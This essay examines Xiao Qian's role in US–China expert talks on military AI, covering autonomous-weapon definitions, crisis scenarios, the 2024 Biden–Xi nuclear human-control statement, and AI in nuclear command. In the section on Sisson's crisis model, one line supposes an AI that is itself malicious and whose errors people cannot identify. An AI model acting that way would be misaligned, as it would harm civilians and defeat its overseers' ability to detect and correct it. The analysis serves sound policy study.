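# Xiao Qian on military AI risks, autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control

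## The Tsinghua–Brookings talks and autonomous weapons, 2019 to 2024

Xiao Qian is a Chinese specialist in international security and a former diplomat. Since 2019 she has taken part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). She is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. According to her official CISS biography, *Xiao Qian*, she served in the Foreign Ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2015 she joined the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature, and in January 2019 she joined Tsinghua, where she helped establish both institutes. Her background is in diplomacy rather than engineering, and much of her published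 work on weapons reports the conclusions of a group.

The talks are a Track II dialogue, in which the participants are experts who do not represent their governments, though they may report to them. Their main early subject was the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition, and the dispute is important. The usual demand is that such weapons remain under human control, meaning that a person makes a given decision and has the time and information to make it. Rivals who will not limit their forces can still adopt confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines or shared definitions, which make each side's conduct easier to interpret. The underlying concern is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race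 for arms.

### How the talks began and how they worked

On July 9, 2019, CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice foreign minister, moderated it, and the speakers included a researcher from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Xiao (listed as "QIAN" in the automated transcript) recalled that people from Brookings asked Fu after the session whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. She said that Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and then president of Brookings, launched the project, and that the first round took place in Beijing on October 23.

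Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks on the American side, said at the same webinar that they began because people in both capitals often spoke of an AI arms race, trust was low, and the two governments barely communicated on the subject. He also thought AI norms might spread the way norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had, starting between two powers and then reaching other states.

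In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng, a fellow at CISS, write that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst, and chose third countries for meetings in person (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). They invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. Several rounds moved online because of the pandemic. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists nine rounds by February 2024. Meetings in Bali that June and Venice that October brought the total to eleven by the time of the webinar. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count fourteen by June 2026 in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*.

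The talks were unofficial, but some participants had defense backgrounds or affiliations. Colin Kahl, who came to lead the American team, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. The Chinese team included retired senior colonels, and according to CISS, the Chinese project lead at the fifth round was Zhu Qichao of the military's National University of Defense Technology. Such participants cannot commit their governments, but they know which officials to contact afterwards.

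The teams published nothing for the first year. Meserole thought the privacy and the dinners helped, but he considered an exchange of memos before the early rounds most important. In these memos, each team described how it thought AI systems fail. If each side believes that the other does not understand these failures and will field unsafe weapons, each has a reason to cut corners on safety too. The memos weakened that reason by letting each team see that the other did understand the failures.

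The first public results came in December 2020. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, reported that both teams wanted AI-enabled weapons to operate under appropriate human oversight or control and to comply with international law, especially the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep force proportionate. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'. In April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass, another leader of the American team, reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November 2024.

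In Xiao's personal view, the talks had met their original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. That claim is fairly modest but hard to check, since the evidence for trust among the participants is their own word. She also conceded that tension between the two countries had limited progress, and said that new American sanctions made the next conversation harder. Doubts about Track II work are common even among people who do it. In May 2024, a separate US–China series met in Thailand. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that every meeting surely included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the message to Beijing faster.

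### The glossary

The teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things. At the fifth round, in October 2021, they compared definitions of key military AI terms, and they later set up a working group on terminology. According to CISS, by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had reached what the institute calls joint interpretation on 25. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. In Bali they went through 23 terms. Brookings published the American glossary on August 30, 2024, and CISS published a Chinese one the same year.

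Accounts differ on what the two sides agreed about the 25 terms. Xiao and Zhu write of a consensus on them. Kahl and Hass say that in the Munich discussion the teams compared what each government's agencies had published rather than looking for shared definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) fit the second account better, because each team wrote its own definitions. The American team states that its definitions are not official.

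The two entries on "meaningful human control" show what such a comparison can bring out. The Chinese experts begin by noting that this is not an official military term but a concept from scholarly papers. As they understand it, humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points in the mission, such as target verification and the moment before a strike, so that the attack does not rest only on the judgment of sensors or software. The American experts borrow their definition from a 2015 paper by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and give it three components:

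- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful;
- designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators have the training to exercise it.

Both teams want human judgment in the use of force, but they define human control differently, and neither definition is binding. For the Chinese experts, control means that people confirm actions during the mission, while the Americans focus on the quality of the decision and on preparation that may come long before the battle.

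If a commander sent a well-tested drone to hunt warships in an area that held only enemy vessels, and nobody approved the individual strike, this could meet the American conditions but not the Chinese one, read literally. If an operator instead approved every strike within two seconds, on a recommendation the operator had no means of checking, this would satisfy the letter of the Chinese entry but fail the American conditions. A treaty that required meaningful human control without defining it would therefore permit different weapons in each country, and each could sincerely accuse the other of cheating. The American definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes one that waits for confirmation before each strike, because it covers only weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

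Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, told the webinar that the discussion of this term was an attempt to map such differences as well as settle on a definition. The other US–China series had the same problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing.

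Xiao's precedent for the exercise is the joint glossary of key nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), all nuclear powers, published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Xiao asked at the webinar why, if those countries could reach consensus on something so sensitive, China and the United States should not do so on AI. Zhu had made a similar argument in December 2021, proposing in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu 2021) an AI glossary modeled on an earlier Chinese–American one on nuclear security.

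The precedent shows that rivals can agree on sensitive vocabulary, but it is weaker as a guide to AI. Nuclear terms had decades of doctrine and treaties behind them, while the Chinese entry on human control had no official text to cite. Ten years is also a very long time in AI. Unlike the nuclear powers, the Tsinghua and Brookings teams have not produced a joint text.

### The scenario exercises

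Definitions could not show how people would behave in a crisis. Xiao and Zhu write that participants turned to hypothetical cases because there were few real cases of military AI to study. The fifth round included five short hypothetical cases in which autonomy or AI led to escalation. Later scenarios covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

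Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. At the Brookings webinar she said that she never named the countries and made sure that even she could not tell which was China and which was the United States. In the scenarios, something went wrong by accident that could have happened to either side and that neither wanted, so nobody had to defend their own country. When the Chinese and American experts met in person, they played on mixed teams and worked through how an AI system's mistake in a conventional war could escalate the conflict against both sides' wishes. The topics included accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. Schneider had put AI and nuclear use in the first set of scenarios, unsure whether the group was ready to discuss the subject, and found that it was.

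The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider thought the differences between the proposals showed what each side feared most, though she did not say what those differences were. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, came away thinking that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that can drive escalation. Lu also noted that almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop. Xiao and Zhu likewise report that experts from both countries stressed the role of humans in managing a crisis.

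Leaving out the names removes the suspicion that would shape a real incident between these two countries. Participants in the separate series that met in Thailand also used fictional countries, in a scenario where a faulty algorithm kills the other side's pilot. They soon concluded that in a relationship as tense as the American–Chinese one, nobody would believe that a fault had caused the death. The unnamed-country games can show that both teams fear the same accident, but not whether either government would accept that it had been an accident.

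### The April 2024 article and the question of a ban

Xiao and Zhu published their article a few weeks before the first official US–China dialogue on AI. In its best-known sentence, they wrote that scholars in the project generally believed the governance of AI-enabled weapons, particularly autonomous ones, to be "paramount." Xiao repeated the point in January 2025, again attributing it to the scholars. She evidently shares their judgment, but her article with Zhu offers little argument for it beyond a warning that military AI must not be allowed to upset strategic stability. Fu and Allen had given reasons earlier. Allen listed AI systems that fail in unexpected ways, fighting that escalates at machine speed, and weapons that hit civilians by mistake or fall into the hands of non-state groups. Fu added that an enemy could corrupt a system's training data and so mislead the commanders who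 rely on it.

Xiao and Zhu called the subject paramount but expected the governments to avoid it, because AI has both civilian and military uses, trust was low, an American presidential election was coming, and Washington's future China policy was uncertain. They thought broader questions of AI governance would get onto the agenda more easily. Zhu had made much the same forecast with Wang Yifan in a January 2024 article, which CSIS, another Washington think tank, translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Zhu and Wang pointed to the sensitivity of strategic forces and the difficulty of inspecting software-based systems. Kahl and Hass, writing in the same month as Xiao and Zhu, urged the governments to take up military AI directly. Xiao and Zhu concluded instead that if officials could not discuss it, Track II experts had to go on doing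 so.

They also suggested that those experts develop a framework for grading weapons by their levels of autonomy and intelligence, then use open sources to sort existing systems into the grades. In the first rounds of the talks, the Chinese side had already proposed five levels of weapon autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules could specify the human role at each. Xiao and Zhu's version adds intelligence as a second measure. This makes sense because a weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent, like an old-fashioned sea mine that attacks without human approval.

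A graded scheme would let negotiators treat a missile-defense gun differently from a machine that learns and searches for targets on its own. But according to the article, the two teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, so they lacked agreed axes for the chart. Relying on open sources is another weakness, because photographs and sales brochures show a drone's range and payload much better than they show how much its software decides, and an update can change the software's role overnight.

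In her English-language article and remarks on the talks, Xiao takes no position on whether autonomous weapons should be banned. Fu wrote in 2020 that global consensus on a total ban would be hard to reach and that the militarization of AI was all but inevitable; she preferred to bring the weapons under existing law. Xiao is listed first among the members of the group that wrote the Chinese glossary, which quotes Beijing's official proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Neither Fu's text nor the glossary should be taken as Xiao's own view.

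### Beijing's position, and Schneider's remark

China set out that proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons. The paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, run without human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China would consider a treaty against weapons that have all five traits. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous so long as they stay under human control and a person can suspend them at any time, and each country would decide on its own measures for them. The prohibited class is very narrow, because a weapon with an off switch no longer has all five traits. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a group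 of European states proposed instead to outlaw any lethal system that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. China's *Working paper* (2025) still treats the same UN forum as the best place to discuss the matter.

At the January 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI compared. No one answered at first. Schneider then said that nobody on the panel could speak for either military, but that she had noticed an asymmetry throughout the dialogue. The United States had already published and discussed its policies, she said, while "we're still waiting" for similar public commentaries from the Chinese side.

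Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) had been public in English for three years. In it, China calls for weapons to remain under human control, with humans able to suspend them at any time. China also calls for operator training, limits on the military use of data, and no premature use of dangerous technology. Zhu listed the paper that same month, alongside the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, as material for the two governments to discuss.

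The position paper, however, offers very little guidance on what the Chinese military must do. It addresses almost every demand to "countries" in general, and it names no Chinese authority that must approve an autonomous weapon and no test that the weapon must pass. By contrast, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the department's own personnel to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Schneider was right about rules of that sort, as the two glossaries show. In the entry for "autonomous weapons", the American experts could quote the Pentagon's directive, while the Chinese experts quoted a paper that their diplomats had written for the United Nations.

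## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement and how Xiao Qian uses it

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Xiao and Zhu had predicted a few weeks earlier that the two sides would avoid military AI, and the public record suggests they were right. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) covers safety and risk management and does not mention weapons. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese officials came from the Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. Neither list includes a defense ministry.

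Almost a year later, Xiao (2025) wrote in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* that both governments had praised the meeting but wanted to discuss different things. The Chinese side stressed the development of AI, objected to American trade restrictions, and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. The Americans concentrated on safety risks and on what she calls China's "so-called misuse of AI". Her wording here is close to Beijing's. The White House had complained slightly more broadly of misuse "including by the PRC".

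A Chinese commentator on the blog Geopolitechs noticed the same mismatch in the delegations. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, although the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The commentator concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange about AI safety. He or she called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still expected a second round.

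The Biden administration and Beijing never held another official meeting after Geneva. Xiao blames the general lack of trust, the tightening of American export controls during 2024 and the trade war that followed. These are plausible reasons, but she does not discuss whether Beijing also held back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the Geneva meeting had produced no meaningful progress. As Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, it was still the last official meeting when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

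### The wording from Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons on November 16, 2024, when they met in Lima, Peru. (Xiao's April 2025 essay mistakenly places Lima in Chile, but this does not affect her argument.) According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", and the rest of the clause is identical.

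The surrounding text differs more. The White House added that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. The main Chinese readout contains neither point, but a few hours later the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), that contains both. Beijing therefore accepted the language on military AI, though a comparison of only the two main readouts would not show this.

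The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of these texts, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection explicit by reporting that the presidents want human control "instead of AI". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also presented the sentence to reporters as a step on AI safety and said that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

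Washington had wanted a statement from China on human control of nuclear weapons for some time. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On May 2, 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia for a similar statement, according to the New Straits Times' *Declare only humans, not AI, can deploy nuclear weapons* (2024). In September, 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a nonbinding "blueprint" on military AI. It also called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi accepted shorter wording that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

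### Nuclear command as a chain

The difference between "the decision" and "all actions" is large because a leader's decision comes late in a long process. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the whole set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In simplified form it has seven links:

1. Sensors: satellites and radars pick up rocket engines or objects in flight.
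2. Warning: computers and crews judge whether the signals look like an attack.
3. Assessment: officers estimate its size, its origin and how certain they are.
4. Options: planners give the leader a set of possible responses.
5. Decision: the leader orders nuclear use or withholds it.
6. Transmission: networks carry the order to the forces and prove that it is genuine.
7. Launch: crews fire the weapons.

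The Lima statement covers the fifth link. By implication, it also rules out a machine that sends the order or fires on its own, because no human would have made the decision. It does not restrict AI in the first four links.

Suppose a country plans to retaliate before incoming missiles land, a posture known as launch on warning. Its satellites detect a routine foreign rocket launch, and an AI system classifies it as an attack with 95 percent confidence. A second system ranks three possible responses, with a strike on the enemy's missile silos at the top. The leader has eight minutes to decide, reads a one-page summary, asks the general on the line whether the system is reliable, and picks the first option. A human made the decision, so the country has technically complied with the Lima statement, but the leader acted on one system's false alarm and chose the response another system had ranked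 first.

The 95 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Imagine a warning system that never misses an attack and raises a false alarm for only one in every 10,000 harmless events. If one event in a million is a real attack, the system will produce about 100 false alarms for each true one, so only about 1 percent of its alarms will be real. The odds of a real attack would be higher in a crisis, but nobody would know by how much. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, add that NC3 data are secret and scarce, so developers cannot easily train a system for events they failed to anticipate. They say it might misread space debris or a routine rocket launch, for example.

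Jack Shanahan, formerly of the Pentagon's AI center, thinks this part of the chain deserves more attention than the launch order. Shanahan (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, and that people under extreme stress tend to trust machines too much. The US Air Force owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and weapons networks feed into them. A leader might not know that AI had shaped the briefing. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

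### Did the Track II talks lead to the statement?

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Colin Kahl recalled the experts' agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions and said the teams were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the talks, seemed to go further and credit the glossary, though the automated transcript is garbled there.

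The timing fits Kahl's account. The experts' agreement was public seven months before the Lima meeting, and both governments were receiving reports on the talks. Chinese officials could therefore have learned that well-connected Chinese experts found the principle acceptable, and American officials that it was worth asking for.

But Beijing had also heard the idea directly from the American government. The 2022 promise was public, Dean had asked China to match it, and Chinese diplomats had seen a version of it at the Seoul summit, so China would have faced the same request without the Track II talks. Kahl had every reason to want the talks to matter, but he said only that the presidents endorsed the principle, not that the experts had persuaded them. Xiao spoke several times at the same webinar about what the talks had achieved and never mentioned Lima. Testimony from the officials who negotiated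 the sentence could settle whether the talks influenced it, but Kahl offered none.

### Xiao's two uses of the statement

In April 2025 Xiao devoted only one sentence to the statement, calling it "widely acclaimed by the international community." In the next sentence she complained that nearly a year had passed since the Geneva meeting without a date for a second one.

By November, Xiao (2025) was calling the understanding "a valuable precedent" in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a response to the American scholar Melanie Sisson. In her view, it showed that national security concerns need not prevent the two countries from agreeing on matters that affect the future of humanity. She also made its wording firmer, writing that humans "must always" keep control, whereas the presidents had affirmed a "need" to do so.

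The Lima statement is good evidence for Xiao's claim that rivals can agree on existential matters, but it is also some evidence against the advice she gives in the same passage. She recommends that both governments mark off areas too sensitive for cooperation and begin with easier ones, such as AI safety principles and best practices. Few subjects are more sensitive than nuclear command, yet the presidents agreed on it while the officials' dialogue on AI safety, supposedly the easier subject, was making no progress.

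Neither essay discusses AI in early warning, in assessments or in the options a leader receives. This does not show that Xiao thinks those uses are safe, since both essays are short and mostly about trust between the two countries, but it is a gap given that she treats the statement as a model. Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao has been more specific, proposing in May 2026 to extend the consensus to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

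### Was it a cheap promise?

Human control over nuclear launch was probably easy to agree on. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), published on the day of the talks, quoted Paul Scharre, an American expert on military AI, who called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". Shanahan considers automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe". As of September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

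Chinese experts appear to hold similar views. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, found that Chinese analysts place relatively little trust in AI for NC3 and stress human intervention. They worry about errors nobody can explain, less time to decide, and data an enemy may have corrupted. A government that follows this advice gives up very little by promising that a human will decide.

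China may have given up something, though. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, collected Chinese writing from before the statement and found a wide range of research on AI in nuclear forces. One of the texts lists three uses: better intelligence analysis and decision support, better command systems, and missile launchers with more autonomy. These are possibilities rather than Chinese plans, but the third comes fairly close to what the presidents later ruled out. China's absence from the Seoul blueprint also suggests that Beijing saw some drawback to such pledges, although that document covered much more than nuclear weapons.

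Chinese experts more actively debate the use of AI in the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Alex Lewis Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes experts who think AI could sort warning data and tell real alarms from false ones, giving leaders more time. Some also foresee AI suggesting responses. Others object that there is too little good data to train such models, or that an enemy could mislead them with deepfakes and planted information. The Pentagon believes that China is building sensors that would give it the option of launch on warning, and Richter argues that this increases the incentive to use AI. Requiring human control of the decision does not settle these disagreements, because a person would still make the decision in each of these uses.

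The statement also doesn't address what may be the main Chinese fear. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry about American AI finding China's mobile missiles and submarines, so that the United States could destroy them before China could retaliate. AI could help the United States do this even with a human in charge of every launch. Shanahan also considers such tracking especially destabilizing, because a country that expects to lose its weapons has more reason to use them first.

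It is hard to know how far the Chinese and US militaries have gone in adopting AI. Yuan, citing Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and others, writes that there is little public information on AI in China's nuclear forces. The US military is more open. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analyzing vast streams of data. This suggests that AI is producing nuclear warnings but doesn't prove it, because the command has other missions too. Kimball calls a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient. He wants states to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and to ban AI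 from choosing nuclear targets. These commitments would deny both militaries tools they may want.

A promise that is easy to make can still be useful. Shanahan notes that believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, and a public commitment from the top may weaken that belief a little. The American commitment has also outlasted Biden. According to Kimball, Washington pledges in its 2026 report on its duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. This pledge goes further than the one in Lima, where the presidents did not mention the information behind a decision. A harder test of Xiao's precedent would be whether Beijing would agree to "informing" and whether Washington would explain what it means by the word.

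## The security dilemma and the steps proposed in 2025

Xiao's 2025 essays focus more on why the two governments found it so hard to cooperate than on what the talks had achieved. She attributed the difficulty to mistrust. She first argued this in her April essay on trust, which she published on the website China-US Focus, and returned to it in November in a debate about military AI.

The April essay begins with a column by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times, who called after a visit to China for the United States and China to work together on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. He compared this to Soviet–American nuclear arms control. Xiao agreed and asked what trust between states consists of. She identified three elements, credibility, predictability and reliability, by drawing on two English dictionaries, two Chinese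 dictionaries and the term's usual meaning in international relations.

She found all three lacking. Suspicion between the two governments makes credibility "impossible to achieve," and the early foreign policy of Trump's second term had left little predictability. Reliability is partly a technical problem. AI systems hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact, and people cannot inspect how they reach their answers.

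Distrust of a rival and distrust of a machine need different remedies. Better testing can make a model more reliable, but Beijing still won't know what Washington intends to do with it. The three elements also don't always occur together, since a government can find a rival very predictable and still expect harm from it. Xiao quotes one dictionary definition of trust as the belief that someone is good and honest and will not harm you, which requires far more than predictability. She doesn't say how much of this trust two nuclear powers need, concluding only that rebuilding a basic level of trust is "the only way out."

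### Sisson's model of an AI crisis

In November 2025, Brookings published an exchange between four participants in the Track II dialogue: Melanie Sisson and Colin Kahl from the American side, and Xiao and Sun Chenghao from CISS. They wrote under their own names, so their disagreements are easier to see than in the joint reports.

Sisson opened with a model of how military AI could cause a crisis that harms civilians. The crisis has four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. It can begin with one of three kinds of technical failure:

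- an error in the AI model that people can identify;
- an error they cannot identify, because the model is a black box or the AI is itself malicious;
- a signal distorted by natural causes, including conditions in space.

It can also begin with a government's actions. Sisson lists four such cases. A government may disrupt a function, for example by corrupting data, or destroy it with a cyberattack or a physical weapon. Either act may be deliberate, or it may be accidental or unauthorized.

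Suppose country A sends an armed drone to patrol a contested strait. In the initiation phase, glare off the water distorts the camera image, and the software classifies country B's supply ship as a missile boat about to fire. The action is the drone's missile launch, and the effect is a burning ship, nine dead sailors and an oil slick near a fishing port. B doesn't see the glare, only a missile hitting its ship, as it would if A had ordered the attack. In the response phase, B's government may rescue the crew and demand an explanation, or it may bomb the drone's base. If B then uses its own AI system to decide which of A's aircraft to shoot down, another error could start a second crisis during the first.

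Governments cannot regulate every such path at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. One is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability, and the ranking can depend on it. Suppose a mistaken drone strike has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and would kill 20 people. Its expected toll is 0.2 deaths. A false nuclear warning that led to war might kill 50 million, but nobody has the data to tell whether the chance of that is one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a million, the expected toll is 50 deaths and the warning system should come first, while at one in a billion the toll is 0.05 and the drone should come first.

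Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system causes a crisis. But some scenarios are unforeseeable, and the count depends on how finely analysts divide the rest. A ship misread by day and a ship misread by night could be one scenario or two. The last method is to rank systems by maturity and start with those closest to military use. Sun considers this the most practical method, but warns that a technology that looks immature may suddenly enter service. Sun therefore wants to focus on mature systems while monitoring new ones. Sisson says governments can also weight any of the rankings by expected harm to civilians. Sisson sees no reason to have more confidence in one method than another, but says this uncertainty does not excuse inaction.

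### Xiao's reply

Xiao praised the model and then largely left it behind. In her view, both countries must first break free of the security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's term for the way one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke countermeasures. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), Herz described groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power in order to be safe, this frightens the others into doing the same, and a "vicious circle" begins. Xiao's summary is faithful to this. She breaks the idea into four elements and finds each in the AI rivalry:

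1. Anarchy: no binding global treaty governs AI, and the major powers regulate it in different ways.
2. Suspicion and fear: China's rise alarmed Washington, which tightened export controls and investment screening, and China regards these as containment.
3. Competitive self-protection: wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, new technologies and other threats push states toward protectionism and security competition.
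4. Less security for everyone: American technology restrictions and exclusive alliances have not made the world safer, and surveys find a widespread sense of insecurity.

The lack of a treaty fits Herz's concept of anarchy reasonably well. The wars are poor examples of self-protection, because they are not steps that China or the United States took to protect itself in AI. Surveys of general unease also cannot show that AI competition caused it.

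A bigger problem is that nearly all the protective measures on Xiao's list are American. In a security dilemma each side's precautions frighten the other, so her account covers only about half of it. She describes China as growing, investing and meeting resistance. She mentions its military rise but none of its military AI programs, although Sisson had named both countries' armed forces as active developers.

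Her main evidence may not fit the concept of a security dilemma. By her own definition, states in such a dilemma undermine each other's security inadvertently. But she wrote in April that American officials consider absolute technological superiority over China essential. If so, the export controls are meant at least partly to slow China down, and Beijing has understood them correctly. More trust would not settle that dispute, because it does not rest on a misunderstanding.

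Xiao also misquotes Sisson as saying that there is no "method for creating a hierarchy" of risks. Sisson wrote that there are many such methods, and that cooperation depends on whether governments can agree on one. Xiao is right that Sisson sees no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI crisis. But that is because there is too little data about accidents, a problem two close allies would also face, and it has little to do with the intentions of rivals.

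Scholars also disagree about whether states can escape a security dilemma. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in one and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, Xiao is asking for the impossible, and the two governments can only make their competition less dangerous. Others think the dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That offers little encouragement for AI, since similar software can guide an interceptor or a strike missile.

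Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and suggests four steps:

1. Both countries should stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle and manage their competition through transparency and predictability.
2. They should set "red lines" around areas too sensitive for cooperation, and work together on less sensitive ones.
3. They should cooperate on AI safety, where scientists from both countries already work together.
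4. They should support AI governance through the United Nations and help developing countries build AI capacity.

Much of this was already in the April essay. Xiao doesn't name a weapon or a specific military system in any of the steps, but the first two touch on military matters. She thinks a technical discussion like Sisson's ranking of risks would be a good start, wants official channels kept open even in a crisis, and cites the 2024 Biden–Xi statement as a precedent. The other two steps are about AI in general, although the international mechanism she proposes for regulating "AI-related behavior" could in principle cover armed forces.

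### Red lines and human control

Sun also asks for red lines, meaning military uses of AI that the major technological powers agree are strictly off limits, much like a taboo. Xiao uses the term for subjects on which the governments will not cooperate, and she wants both sides to resist adding more.

The two meanings can lead to opposite results. If Washington drew Xiao's kind of red line around its nuclear early-warning systems, officials would not discuss AI in those systems and would talk instead about best practices for civilian AI. Sun's kind would require officials to discuss the systems in some detail, because they would have to agree on what AI must never do in them. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes breaking the process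 into steps to find the specific risks. Two delegations could easily endorse "red lines" without noticing that they disagreed. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams wrote their glossaries to catch this kind of confusion, but Xiao and Sun, who use the term differently, work at the same Chinese institute.

Sun is also much more specific than Xiao about human control. Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action; a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene; and a human out of the loop. Sun wants one of the first two arrangements for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems gradually run without constant human control. Sun adds that human control must be demonstrable, because in many systems the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

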